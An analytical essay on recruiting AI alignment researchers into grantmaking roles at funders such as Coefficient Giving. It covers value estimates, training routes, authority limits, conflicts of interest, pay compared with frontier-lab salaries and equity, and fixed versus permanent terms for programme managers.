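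Some strong researchers lack the skill for grantmaking, as Mendel's team has found, and even someone who starts with good judgement may lose it. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Chen published in 2026, Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong said he didn't believe in grantmaking as a specialist profession, because full-time grantmakers stop experiencing the work they judge. He thought that Coefficient had stayed on course only while many of its staff were also researchers who published their ideas, and that it had since given this up. Habryka was planning a rival system for distributing grants, so he had an interest in this view. The time Mendel spends on papers and conferences partly answers Habryka's objection, but it doesn't replace the experience of running experiments that fail.

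A rough formula shows how much these doubts matter. Let *B* be the money the researcher would direct in a year, *e* the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, *d* the share of the grants' value that an empty post would lose, and *i* the improvement over whoever else would get the job. Then:

yearly gain = *B* × [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *i*]

Suppose that *B* is $30 million, the post has a 50% chance of staying empty if the researcher doesn't take it, leaving it empty would lose 20% of the value, and the researcher's grants would be 10% better than the runner-up's. The gain is then worth $4.5 million of good grants. This is well below the "tens of millions" in Mendel's version, but it is nine times the value of a researcher whose work costs $500,000 a year and is worth about that much. If leaving the post empty would lose half the value, because time is short or the best projects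 would never start, the gain rises to $9 million.

The comparison also has to include what research loses. The loss is small when a lab can replace the researcher within months, but some researchers lead a line of work that would stop without them. The best judges of research also read colleagues' drafts, train students and talk labs out of bad year-long projects, and none of this appears in their list of papers. On the first set of figures above, a funder shouldn't try to hire someone if it would rather pay $5 million a year than see them leave research.

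As the field grows, more money makes each grantmaker more valuable, but it also makes good projects scarcer relative to the funding available. Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects, says he often tells very young people who want to help direct the coming money to start something that can use it instead. He and Habryka were talking about people with little experience. A researcher with ten years in alignment is better placed both to direct money and to start the kind of organisation for which Coefficient is now paying recruiters to find founders.

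The best recruit may be a good researcher whose project could continue without them, who knows a field that nobody on the grantmaking team covers, and who already spends more time than they should on other people's work.

### Finding and persuading them

Alignment researchers seldom answer advertisements for grantmaking jobs. Cotra found Nadeau through a private hiring round, which she said took much less organising than a public one. A private round reaches people who would never apply, but only those whom staff already know or hear about. To find others, a funder can check its records for outside advisers, who have often commented on past proposals, and see which of them spotted problems that later arose. It can also consider researchers whom grantees thank for improving a project.

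Funders also lose people who come to them. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* wrote that he was qualified to make grants for research on increasing human intelligence, which some people in AI safety consider an important second or third priority. He had messaged a couple of people at Coefficient, hoping for a quick yes or no on whether to apply, and had heard nothing. The answer may well have been no, but an organisation that says it is desperate for specialists should make someone responsible for replying.

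Mendel told researchers who were unhappy with Coefficient's choices that if the team wasn't funding something they cared about, they could join and fund it themselves. This gives a specialist a better reason to move than a general appeal to impact, and it attracts people who disagree with the current staff. Cotra's experience suggests that a researcher who arrives with a strong view also needs a senior colleague with the time and knowledge to argue about it, and should meet that colleague before accepting the job.

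The offer should also specify what the researcher would give up. It can state how much of the week will be technical, who will handle budgets and boards, whether the researcher may publish, and which decisions they will make alone. A paid trial of a few weeks lets the researcher check whether the job matches this description. During her own trial at METR, Cotra considered the rhythm of the work and how she got on with the people, because she had decided that she used to underrate these things. She now thinks that a person's manager matters a huge amount.

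### Training routes

Coefficient's stream in the MATS fellowship is the closest thing to an apprenticeship in funding alignment research. Fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area investigate grants with a mentor, write up their conclusions, process incoming proposals and may draft a section of a request for proposals. They also interview experts to assess ideas for new projects, and pitch neglected work to people who might do it. Two of the four mentors, Mendel and Nadeau, are former researchers, and the other two come from operations and consulting. MATS says fellows get about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team. It asks for clear communication, judgement and pragmatism as well as a technical background, though it is slightly less strict about generalists' technical background.

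The Astra Fellowship, at the Berkeley research centre Constellation, is broader. Its strategy and governance stream runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month. Constellation says it opened the stream because the organisations it hosts kept asking for people who think strategically and act on their own initiative, and often didn't find them even among graduates of established programmes. It has more than 25 mentors, including Claire Zabel of Coefficient. Most fellows do research rather than grantmaking, so a fellow who wants to try grantmaking has to choose a mentor carefully.

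Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. That figure covers every kind of job in the field. Many of the fellows would probably have found such work anyway, since the programme selects people already committed to the field.

Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, teaches grantmaking. In its 2022 pilot, six people from five foundations studied full-time for four weeks, with a handbook of more than 300 pages and daily projects. In one exercise, the group had to agree which proposals to fund and how much to give each. In another, participants made these decisions separately while guessing what the others would do, so that their combined funding for a project would not be too much or too little.

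All six participants said the course had changed how they would make grants, and all gave it the top score for whether they would recommend it. One guessed at an improvement of at least 30%. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Foundation Entrepreneurship* calls the pilot very successful on this basis, but six people's ratings of their own progress are weak evidence, and nobody compared their later grants with those of similar funders. The organisers concluded that few funders could spare a whole month, and that meeting other funders had been more valuable than expected.

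The current version of Ambitious Impact's grantmaking program is free and takes three hours a week for seven weeks, in groups of six to eight, according to *AIM Grantmaking program for funders*. The cohort that started in August 2025 was for people who fund work on food systems, climate and animal welfare. The program would teach an alignment researcher how to vet a proposal, but not which alignment proposals are good. A funder could get most of the benefit by running the program's two mock exercises in-house with old alignment applications.

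None of these courses gives trainees a budget. Training for Good's *Impact Grantmaking*, planned in 2022, would have given them one. About 20 people with some expertise in a field would have studied for ten hours a week over eight weeks, then recommended grants worth at least $50,000. The trial version left out the money. This is unfortunate because deciding on real applications means turning some people down, which Hazell found one of the hard parts of the job.

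Before Anthropic's listing, an aspiring grantmaker proposed a fellowship in AI safety grantmaking. He argued that anyone can learn policy research from published work, whereas funders keep their reasoning in private documents for fear of hostile press coverage. A fellow working at a funder could read those documents and help a mentor with daily work. A friend of his compared joining Open Philanthropy to assimilating into a foreign culture, and complained that the organisation repeatedly tested people for this without teaching it. He knew a student who had earned more from Open Philanthropy's work trials than from his actual job.

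Coefficient's MATS stream already offers much of what he wanted, but only to a few people. One risk of the idea is that someone who learns by reading a funder's old decisions learns to decide as its staff do, when a researcher may be worth hiring because they would have decided differently. To guard against this, a fellow could write down their own verdict on each old case before reading the funder's.

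### The first year

A researcher who joins a funder should spend the first weeks watching investigations from start to finish, including a rejection and a renewal, because they will learn more from those than from an easy approval. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator seeks conditional approval for a grant and sometimes has to revise the proposal with the applicant first. After conditional approval, Coefficient Giving collects the legal and practical details and formally recommends the grant to a funding partner. A newcomer should follow at least one proposal that a senior colleague sends back.

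The newcomer's authority can then grow in steps. The limits below are only an example for a funder with a budget like Coefficient's, and they apply to grants the newcomer leads with one colleague's approval.

| Months | Main work | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Shadowing six investigations and helping to lead two | None |
| 4–6 | Small grants in the newcomer's own field | $250,000 |
| 7–9 | Larger grants, one of them in an unfamiliar field, and part of a request for proposals | $1 million |
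| 10–12 | Responsibility for a line of research and one new project | $5 million |

At each step, the approver should reinvestigate one or two of the newcomer's grants and raise the limit if the newcomer's reasons hold up, since the grants' results will come too late to inform this decision. Grants that could do serious harm need a second reader, whatever their size.

This caution reduces how much money a recruit directs. Someone who makes six grants averaging $150,000, then six averaging $600,000 and four averaging $3 million, directs $16.5 million in the year, about half of what Muehlhauser expects from a new recruit. Helping a colleague with large renewals can make up some of the difference. A funder that trusts the recruit after three months should move faster, as Coefficient seems to have done with Mendel, who had much more authority than he had expected.

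The unfamiliar field is included because specialists tend to look for the best project in the area they know. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that people put too little work into comparing areas, and should worry that their weakest grants are worse than obvious ones elsewhere. An interpretability researcher won't notice this unless they have seriously considered a proposal from another area, such as security.

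Researchers who become programme managers immediately face questions of recusal (staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it), because they know the people who apply and the funder often already supports their old employer. Mendel's team, for example, funds Apollo, where he used to work. A sensible rule would recuse a new manager from grants to former employers and to anyone they have worked closely with in the past three years. It would also recuse them from grants to partners and close friends, with no time limit. The manager could answer factual questions in writing but would not rate the proposal, attend the discussion or see the draft recommendation.

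Before making an offer, the funder can list the 30 groups most likely to apply in the candidate's field and mark those with which the candidate has a conflict of interest. A colleague can take those grants if there are only three such groups, but if there are 15, the funder needs a second specialist or a paid outside reviewer, because the candidate couldn't assess half of the likely applicants.

The rule should also cover staff who may leave to join a grantee. While still on the funder's staff, Cotra was discussing a possible job with Redwood Research, one of its large grantees. She was an adviser by then and no longer ran the technical programme, but a manager who is still responsible for the grant should declare such talks on the day they begin and hand the grant over.

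Sometimes recusal isn't enough, because outsiders can't see it. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grantmaking but people weren't sure of that. His marriage to the president of a major AI company added to the confusion. Funders would reduce this kind of doubt by publishing their recusal rules and naming the person who decided each grant that involved a conflict of interest.

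Giving programme managers a day a week for research would partly meet Habryka's objection. For a manager who directs $30 million a year, this would delay about $6 million of grants. If a grant loses a fifth of its value when delayed by a year, the loss is equivalent to $1.2 million of grants. That is a lot, but reasonable if the research keeps the manager's judgement sharp or stops them leaving. The manager could use the time to repeat part of a grantee's experiment or publish the reasoning behind a call for proposals, but should not write papers with applicants or grantees, because that would create new conflicts of interest. If a day is too much, a funder can at least have a generalist take over the non-technical half of large grants, as Coefficient did for Mendel.

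The researcher will also want a way back to research. The funder can ask the old employer to hold a place for a year, or promise three months' salary for research when the job ends. That money shouldn't come as a grant from the programme the person ran. Around the ninth month, someone other than the direct manager should ask whether the researcher wants to stay, move to an advisory post or return to research. They should also ask who the researcher argues with about their work, a question Cotra could have answered clearly long before she took her leave.

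## Setting pay against frontier AI companies

A researcher who becomes a grantmaker may give up a lot of money as well as a research career. Large funders' salaries are fairly close to those at frontier labs, but labs also pay their staff in shares, which philanthropic funders can't offer. At the leading labs, the shares are now worth more than the salaries.

| Grade at Coefficient Giving | Technical team, November 2025 | Other teams, May 2026 |
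|---|---|---|
| Senior program associate | $126,234–171,039 | $151,800–189,000 |
| Associate program officer | $172,389–233,576 | $204,500–254,000 |
| Program officer | Not advertised | $225,000–280,000 |
| Senior program officer | $211,624–286,737 | $257,000–319,500 |

Coefficient Giving's May pay figures are 9% to 21% higher than its November figures for the same grade. It probably raised pay between the two rounds, but they hired for different teams, which may explain some of the difference. In the November round, someone in the San Francisco Bay Area with a strong background in AI research could expect the top of the range, and Coefficient Giving was willing to pay exceptional candidates significantly more. The figures for US staff include a retirement contribution of 15% of pay, capped at about $24,000.

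In June 2026 Coefficient also advertised senior research posts on questions such as how fast it should spend its money. Coefficient Giving's *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* gives a salary range of $319,500 to $416,000, which starts where the range for a senior program officer ends. Someone qualified for both jobs would therefore earn more doing research, even at the same funder.

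The OpenAI Foundation offers its programme officer for AI model safety a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000, close to Coefficient's range. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Catalytic Deployment* lists $270,000 to $330,000 for a post outside AI safety, which suggests that the foundation pays its programme directors a little more.

Anthropic advertised its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job at $350,000 to $500,000 plus shares in March 2026, up from a salary of $315,000 to $340,000 in January. A funder that sets its pay by an old advertisement may therefore offer well below the current rate.

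Lab staff with titles closer to programme manager earn less in cash. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* (2026) lists $162,000 to $240,000, and the company offers $270,000 to $340,000 for a technical program manager in trustworthy AI. The comparison is rough, because these people presumably organise the company's own projects rather than choose which outside research to fund. Coefficient's cash pay is about the same as theirs, and the main difference is that OpenAI also gives shares.

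Advertised ranges may also understate what labs pay. In *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, Ingham (2026) reports from the subsidiary's accounts that its 110 staff had an average salary of about £794,000. The subsidiary does commercial work as well as research, and a few very senior people may have raised the average.

### What the shares are worth

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Share awards made up $1.1 billion of this (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Across 5,300 employees, that is about $830,000 each in shares at an annual rate, plus roughly $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. OpenAI's share awards averaged more, at $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

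The figure from Anthropic's listing is much higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the value of all outstanding employee awards by the number of staff, which gives $43.9 million each. This average is a poor guide to what a new recruit would receive. Nobody outside the company knows how the awards are distributed, and employees who hold options can buy shares for an average of $2.91, while investors paid $83 at the listing. Anthropic would have to be worth more than $40 trillion for shares awarded at $83 to rise by the same multiple.

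The number matters more to a funder hoping to hire someone already at Anthropic. About $85 billion of the total, or $16 million per employee, consists of restricted stock units, which become an employee's own shares only after a set period of work. People who leave early normally lose the units that haven't yet become shares. Again, the average doesn't show how much each person holds, but no funder could make up a loss anywhere near that size. Recruiting a researcher costs far less before they join a lab, or once they own most of their shares.

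### One candidate's choice over four years

Suppose an alignment researcher has two offers, one from a funder at $320,000 a year and one from Anthropic at $425,000, the middle of its advertised range. If neither salary rises, the funder pays $1.28 million over four years and Anthropic pays $1.70 million, a difference of $420,000. Many people would accept earning that much less to do work they preferred.

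The next calculation adds shares, assuming that Anthropic awards the researcher the company average of $830,000 worth a year, or $3.32 million over the four years, and that the researcher sells them all at the end.

| Share price at the end | Anthropic's total over four years | Lead over the funder |
|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | $2.36 million | $1.08 million |
| 50% lower | $3.36 million | $2.08 million |
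| Unchanged | $5.02 million | $3.74 million |
| Doubled | $8.34 million | $7.06 million |

These figures are before tax, and someone living in California would lose about half of the difference to it. The figures also depend heavily on the size of the award. The average includes awards to executives, and a new researcher may get much less. With an award of $300,000 a year and an unchanged share price, Anthropic's lead falls to $1.62 million.

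Share prices can fall. Anthropic's reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, but the company ended the week worth $1.6 trillion, only slightly more than at the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in October and had cut its target to $1.25 trillion by December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*). But this risk gives recruiters a weak argument against lab shares, because with the average award, Anthropic's offer stays more than $1 million ahead even after the kind of crash that Chen worries about (first row of the table).

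A funder would have to raise its offer to $425,000 a year to match the cash pay, and to about $1.26 million to match the whole package if the share price stayed the same.

### What higher pay would cost the funder

For a new grantmaker who directs $30 million a year, a salary of $320,000 is 1.1% of the grants, and a salary of $1 million is 3.3%. The extra $680,000 is worth paying if the funder gets someone whose grants are 2.3% better, a difference far too small to detect in any hiring process.

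The calculation depends on the budget. For a manager who directs $10 million in grants, the two salaries equal 3.2% and 10% of that amount. The new fund that replaces the Long-Term Future Fund started with about $1 million, so a lab-sized salary would use all of it.

A large funder also has to consider how likely a higher offer is to change the candidate's decision. Suppose the candidate has a 60% chance of accepting $320,000, nobody else could fill the post, and a year's vacancy would lose a fifth of the value of $30 million in grants, or $6 million. Offering $1 million wastes $680,000 if the candidate would have accepted the lower figure, but gains the funder $5 million after salary if it turns a refusal into an acceptance. The higher offer breaks even if it raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to about 68%.

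The funder could hardly pay one new recruit three times as much as everyone else, so a single generous offer is a harder decision than this makes it look. If all 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant staff now earned $320,000, raising them to $1 million would cost $29 million a year, or about 2.9% of the $1 billion it expects to give. On the same assumptions about vacancies, the raises would be worthwhile if they gave Coefficient about six grantmakers it couldn't otherwise have had. That is possible for a funder that often hires fewer people than it planned, but only if pay is the reason for the shortfall.

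### Whether candidates refuse over pay

The limited public evidence mostly points to reasons other than pay for funders' hiring difficulties. Mendel and Coefficient's critic both cited reluctance to leave research, and Mendel didn't mention salary. When Coefficient Giving advertised its senior research posts in June, it attributed its past hiring shortfalls to its high bar and didn't say that candidates had turned it down over pay.

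These accounts all come from people who were already talking to the funder, so they leave out any researcher who saw the salary range and never got in touch. Coefficient Giving evidently thought such people existed, because it urged anyone worried about pay to apply anyway and discuss it. Even those who do speak to the funder may be more comfortable talking about their love of research than about their financial needs.

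The jobs people take after leaving a funder don't show how much pay matters either. Some have gone to Anthropic, which offers a different kind of work as well as more money, and Cotra chose a nonprofit.

Someone outside the hiring team could ring each person who declined an offer or an approach, and ask whether they would have said yes at $500,000, or at the original salary with two days a week for research. A funder would learn more about why candidates decline from a dozen of these calls than from anything published so far. Questions about specific alternatives are harder to answer with a polite excuse than a question about motives.

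For many researchers at universities and nonprofits, $320,000 would be a pay rise. Pay matters most for people with lab offers or lab jobs. This group includes the candidates who know most about how companies train and test their newest models. The 1,500 applications for Coefficient's May round suggest that its salaries attract plenty of generalists, but they are weak evidence of whether the salaries attract this much smaller group.

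### Whether to match the labs

Good candidates are scarce, and even $1 million a year is small next to the grants they could make. Low pay also excludes people for reasons unrelated to ability. A researcher with no dependants can decide that an extra $3.7 million isn't important, but one who supports two children and a parent in San Francisco may not be able to. A funder that relies on people's willingness to make financial sacrifices will tend to hire those who are young or already rich.

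The main reason to hesitate about raising pay is the effect on grantees. A programme manager on $1 million would have to go through a nonprofit's budget and ask whether its researchers need $200,000. Grantees would notice, and some would raise their own salaries to keep up. If 60% of Coefficient's $1 billion pays for people, a 10% rise in their pay would cost $60 million a year, twice the cost of the rise for Coefficient's own staff. Some of that money would be well spent, because nonprofits lose researchers to labs too, but a funder should plan for this cost before making its first offer.

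A specialist and a generalist would also find it harder to share large grants, as they have done at Coefficient, if one earned three times as much as the other. Coefficient already pays more for a technical background, but the difference is far smaller.

Higher pay may also attract people who mainly want the money. Someone who turns down $5 million from a lab to earn $1.28 million at a funder gives fairly good evidence that they care about the work, and a funder that pays $1 million a year loses much of that evidence. The evidence was already imperfect, since some people take the lower salary because no lab made them an offer. A more practical worry is that a manager who could earn $1 million nowhere else has a strong reason not to tell the funder when their programme is no longer worth running.

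Donors also have to be comfortable with the salary. A US charity's public tax return lists its highest-paid employees, so a hostile journalist could find a $1 million salary in minutes. Donors who made their fortunes in AI may think such a salary ordinary, but those used to global health charities may not. The funder should ask donors whether they are comfortable with it before it needs to make an urgent offer.

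US law limits what some funders can pay. A tax-exempt charity may not pay its insiders more than similar organisations, including commercial ones, would pay for similar work, and private foundations have their own version of the rule. A board that keeps records of lab salaries for comparable jobs could probably defend a high figure for a technical specialist. Since the start of 2026, a tax-exempt employer also owes a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year, or $42,000 on a $1.2 million package. Coefficient Giving typically employs its US programme staff through a company that is not a tax-exempt charity, so the rules may not apply to it in the same way. Other funders should take legal advice before making an offer of this size.

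On present evidence, a large funder should match the labs' cash but not their shares. Raising a technical specialist's salary from $320,000 to as much as $500,000 costs at most 0.6% of $30 million in grants and removes one reason to refuse the job. The funder should publish a pay scale for technical staff that also covers the specialists it already employs, so that salaries don't depend on negotiating skill. Paying $1 million would add another $500,000 per person and raise most of the objections above, and candidates' decisions may have little to do with money. A funder has good grounds to go further if it asks the people who refused and several say that $1 million would have changed their minds.

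### Recruits who own shares in a lab

Some people at frontier labs no longer need a high salary. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether its newly rich employees would leave. Such people could be the cheapest source of technical expertise a funder will ever have. But many of them will still own shares in the lab they left, and the grants they choose could help or harm it.

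Owning shares in a frontier AI company is a bigger problem in policy grants than in most technical ones. Suppose a recruit keeps $4 million of Anthropic shares while running a programme on independent tests of frontier models. A grantee's critical study of one Anthropic model might lower the share price by 0.1%, if at all, which would cost the recruit $4,000. Hardly anyone would reject a good proposal over that. But if a grant helped to pass a law that cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the recruit would lose $400,000, more than a year's salary at $320,000.

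The subtler risk in technical work is that the recruit keeps the lab's view of the field and has a financial reason not to question it. The recruit might also overcorrect and judge the former employer more harshly than the evidence justifies.

Neither Coefficient's technical advertisement nor the OpenAI Foundation's mentions candidates' shareholdings. Other institutions set a clear standard for financial independence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that elects most of the company's board as having "financially disinterested trustees". US law makes it a crime for federal employees, including DARPA's programme managers, to take part in a matter that directly affects their finances, with an exemption for small holdings of listed shares. Anyone who decides which outside groups get money to examine Anthropic should be at least as independent of the company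 as its trustees.

A funder should at least require candidates to disclose their ties to AI companies before it makes an offer. Candidates should list shares, options, unvested awards and any right to return to a lab, including any held by a spouse or partner. Whoever approves the recruit's grants needs to see the list. Disclosure alone doesn't change the recruit's incentives, though, and the approver still has to guess how far to discount the recruit's recommendations.

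Recusal works well when the conflict covers only a few grants. A manager who funds mathematical theory could keep some Anthropic shares and stay out of the occasional decision that concerns the company. Recusal works badly for someone hired to fund model testing, security or policy, because almost every grant in those areas affects the large labs. Staying out of only the grants that concern the recruit's old lab isn't enough either, since a damaging report on OpenAI might benefit Anthropic's shareholders.

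Selling the shares removes the financial interest completely, but it may take time. In August 2026 Anthropic was considering longer-than-usual bans on selling after its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. OpenAI is still a private company, so its staff have fewer chances to sell. Selling also brings forward a large tax bill, and a recruit who expects the shares to double will see selling as a further pay cut. The funder can reply that most financial advisers would tell the recruit to sell much of the holding anyway.

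Before starting the job, the recruit should commit to selling a fixed number of shares on fixed dates, and leave the trades to a broker. Programme managers often hear results before publication. One who learned from a grantee that an Anthropic model had a serious flaw, then sold Anthropic shares the next morning, could be breaking insider trading law.

Recruits who always meant to give the money away may prefer to donate the shares. Anthropic offers to match such donations by its staff, and Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the matching as a notable cost to the company's investors. Candidates should check whether they would forfeit the match by leaving. A promise to donate later doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the recruit can change their mind. Even an irrevocable gift leaves some conflict if it goes into a charitable account whose spending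 the recruit directs, since a higher share price would give them more to donate. The recruit should arrange for the shares to be sold as soon as the account receives them.

A workable policy might let staff keep up to $50,000 of shares in any one lab if they disclose them, and require them to sell or donate the rest within a year of being free to do so. Until then, a colleague with no such holdings would decide any grant that concerns a frontier lab or the regulation of AI. If such grants make up more than about half of the work the funder wants the recruit to do, the recruit should start in another area or join later.

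These rules would not cover the funder's own financial interests. Even if a programme officer at the OpenAI Foundation has sold every share, the programme's budget still depends on OpenAI's value. A funder whose money is tied to AI companies should publish its holdings in the labs alongside its rules for staff. It should also assign decisions on grants for work that tests or criticises those labs to people whom neither the donor nor the company can dismiss.

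## Fixed terms and permanent posts

A funder also has to decide how long a programme manager's appointment should last. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers hold permanent posts, while the ARPA agencies set an end date before a manager starts. The table gives the agencies' rules, taken mainly from DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?*, IARPA's *Become a Program Manager* and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). IARPA is the American intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is Britain's.

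| Employer | First appointment | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 2 years | Up to 4 years in all |
| ARPA-E | 3 years | Renewable |
| ARPA-H | 3 years | Up to 6 years in all |
| IARPA | 3 to 5 years | None stated |
| ARIA | 3 years | Up to 5 years in all |
| Coefficient Giving | Permanent | Not needed |

DARPA's term limit is less strict than it appears. DARPA's *Program Managers* gives the typical stay as less than five years, but Joshua Elliott, who stayed for about six, told Statecraft that managers have four to six.

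People in permanent posts may not stay long either. Hazell left Coefficient after two and a half years, and Olsson stayed for two to three. Cotra spent nine years at the organisation but led its technical grantmaking for less than two of them, and Mendel moved to another team within about two years of joining the technical one. Nadeau, who arrived in 2023, has been in post longer than any of them. These are only the people whose dates are public, but on this evidence, people in charge of technical grants at Coefficient stay about as long as DARPA managers on fixed terms.

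DARPA, unlike a funder with permanent posts, knows roughly when its managers will leave. By late 2022 everyone who had run Open Philanthropy's technical portfolio had left, some of them for the FTX Foundation, and the portfolio had no leader until Cotra took it over. Fixed terms would have made the funder consider successors a year or two ahead, though they wouldn't have stopped anyone from resigning early.

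### Urgency

Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA manager who now runs ARIA, says that "a time limit accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive." ARPA-E's directors told the National Academies that they expected to have to work hard to find promising ideas in the time they had, whereas people in long-term posts tend to build up constituencies.

All of these people had chosen fixed-term jobs, and Fisher was speaking in an article meant to recruit more of them. The National Academies declined to draw strong conclusions from what the directors said. Azoulay and colleagues call the turnover "likely advantageous", but they didn't compare fixed-term managers with permanent ones. The argument is also weaker for alignment than for batteries, because a grantmaker who expects transformative AI within a few years already has a deadline, and a contract that ends in 2029 adds little to it.

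The urgency of a fixed term can also lead managers to take on too much. Elliott linked his own habit of doing so to the term, since managers with only a few years to get things done start planning the next programme as soon as they have sold one.

Many projects also outlast the manager who started them. Most ARPA-H programmes run for three to five years, while a manager's first term is three years. A manager who launches a four-year programme nine months after arriving will leave 21 months before it ends unless the agency renews the appointment. ARPA-H treats handing programmes to new managers as normal. At ARPA-E, most projects changed director at least once, and this did not hurt their results.

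That is reassuring, but ARPA-E has help that a foundation usually lacks. Its projects have written technical milestones, and it employs contractors with deep technical knowledge who stay when a director leaves. A new alignment nonprofit with general funding may have no milestones, and only one person at the funder may understand what it is trying to do.

A manager near the end of a term may also avoid funding slow work. Someone with 18 months left will find a set of model tests that finishes within a few months more attractive than a theoretical research agenda that no one can judge for six years. Alignment funders already find theory hard to assess, so they should be wary of adding another reason to put it off.

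### Fresh knowledge

Alignment research changes faster than most fields, and a manager who last ran an experiment in 2023 worked with models that are very weak by current standards. IARPA says it uses fixed terms to encourage "fresh thinking", and ARPA-H argues that new managers explore problems their predecessors did not.

The nearest thing to a test is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which is building tools that let AI agents prove mathematically that software and control systems do what they should. David Dalrymple (davidad) led it for almost three years. The original plan included money for specialised AI systems that would use these tools. In November 2025 he dropped that part and put more effort into the tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA later cancelled a planned call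 for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

By the end of April 2026 davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann and stayed on as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, she had helped run it since before it began and had effectively been leading it alongside him. In May ARIA published a revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which names her as programme director. The programme has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure.

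A capable manager can keep up with the technology without leaving. ARIA presents the handover as a case for limited terms, but the man who had designed the original programme made the largest change of direction before the handover, and his successor was the person who knew that programme best. Elliott's switch to language models at DARPA is a similar case.

Changing a programme's method is easier than questioning its aim, though. When davidad changed course, ARIA stressed that its conviction in the vision was unchanged. An outsider might have asked whether mathematical guarantees were the best use of £59 million, but Ammann was unlikely to. A funder that wants turnover to bring this kind of challenge has to appoint a successor who isn't already committed to the plan, and then accept a slower and rougher handover.

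A funder that uses fixed terms also loses what the old manager knew. New managers bring recent technical knowledge, but they don't know that a famous professor praises every former student, or that a group's first application failed because of a co-founder who has since left. A manager who spends a day a week on research, or reads regularly with working scientists, refreshes their technical knowledge, and the funder keeps what they know about applicants and referees.

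### Careers after the post

One reasonable argument for fixed terms is that they may lead programme managers to back stranger projects. People who hope for promotion inside a funder have a reason to avoid embarrassing failures, while a manager who will leave in three years whatever happens has less to fear from the boss.

But someone on a three-year contract will need another job when it ends. Of the 16 directors who had left ARPA-E by May 2017, five had gone to academia, five to industry and two to other federal posts, according to the National Academies. The other four had moved between sectors. Most had therefore joined the kinds of institution that the agency funds, though the figures don't show whether any joined a team they had funded themselves. A former alignment programme manager has far fewer places to go, mostly frontier labs and nonprofits, and most of those nonprofits are current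 or future grantees.

A fixed term can therefore make a programme manager less cautious towards the boss but more lenient towards possible future employers. Even an honest manager may go easier on a grant renewal for a group they would like to work for.

Renewable terms also bring back the first problem. A DARPA manager who wants to stay four years has to satisfy the agency's leaders during the first two, and the safest way to do that may be to fund something that shows results quickly.

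Government rules partly address this. Former ARPA-H managers may never represent a company or university to the government on a particular contract or grant they worked on. For two years after they leave, the same ban covers matters they were responsible for in their last year, even if they didn't work on them. The rules don't stop them from joining a company they funded.

An alignment funder could copy this fairly easily. A ban on working for grantees would leave some managers with almost nowhere to work next and make the post harder to fill. A better policy would let managers take these jobs but keep them out of the new employer's dealings with the funder for two years. During a manager's last year, a colleague would have the final say on large grants to likely employers. Such conflicts can cause problems even for people who don't choose grants. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in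 September 2026 after an MP questioned his new role at Anthropic, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports.

### Whether an end date attracts researchers

Since many good candidates don't want to give up research, a three-year appointment may appeal to them more than a new career. Elliott is a mild example, as he had already arranged a year's leave from the University of Chicago to run a start-up when DARPA rang him. The job has also helped some people's later careers. Azoulay and colleagues list former DARPA managers who went on to run a university, a national institute and DARPA itself.

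An end date may put off other people. A Federal News Network presenter asked Candice Wright of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, whether anyone would leave a great university job for ARPA-H if they couldn't go back. Wright talked about the prestige of a new agency and pointed out that many of its other posts have no time limit. She didn't say whether people would make the move, and GAO's published work on ARPA-H doesn't cover the question either.

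The right to return to their old job is probably what would attract researchers, and it doesn't depend on the funder's contract having an end date. A professor with three years' leave can take a permanent post at a foundation and resign from it in year three. A researcher at a small nonprofit that will have filled their place by then gains nothing from a fixed term and loses some security. So a funder should help candidates negotiate leave from their employers, and let those who like the job stay.

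### One person's hold on a field

Coefficient provides such a large share of alignment funding that one of its programme managers can decide whether a small line of research survives. If that manager fails to see the value of the work and stays for 15 years, the researchers have few other funders to turn to. Turnover lets them make their case to a new manager.

A change of manager can also end work the old manager supported. Suppose that each new manager has an 80% chance of continuing to fund a sound project that takes eight years. On three-year terms, the project goes through two handovers and has a 64% chance of surviving both. On six-year terms, it goes through one and has an 80% chance. Some of the projects that end this way should have ended anyway, but a researcher deciding what to work on will notice the odds and choose a shorter project.

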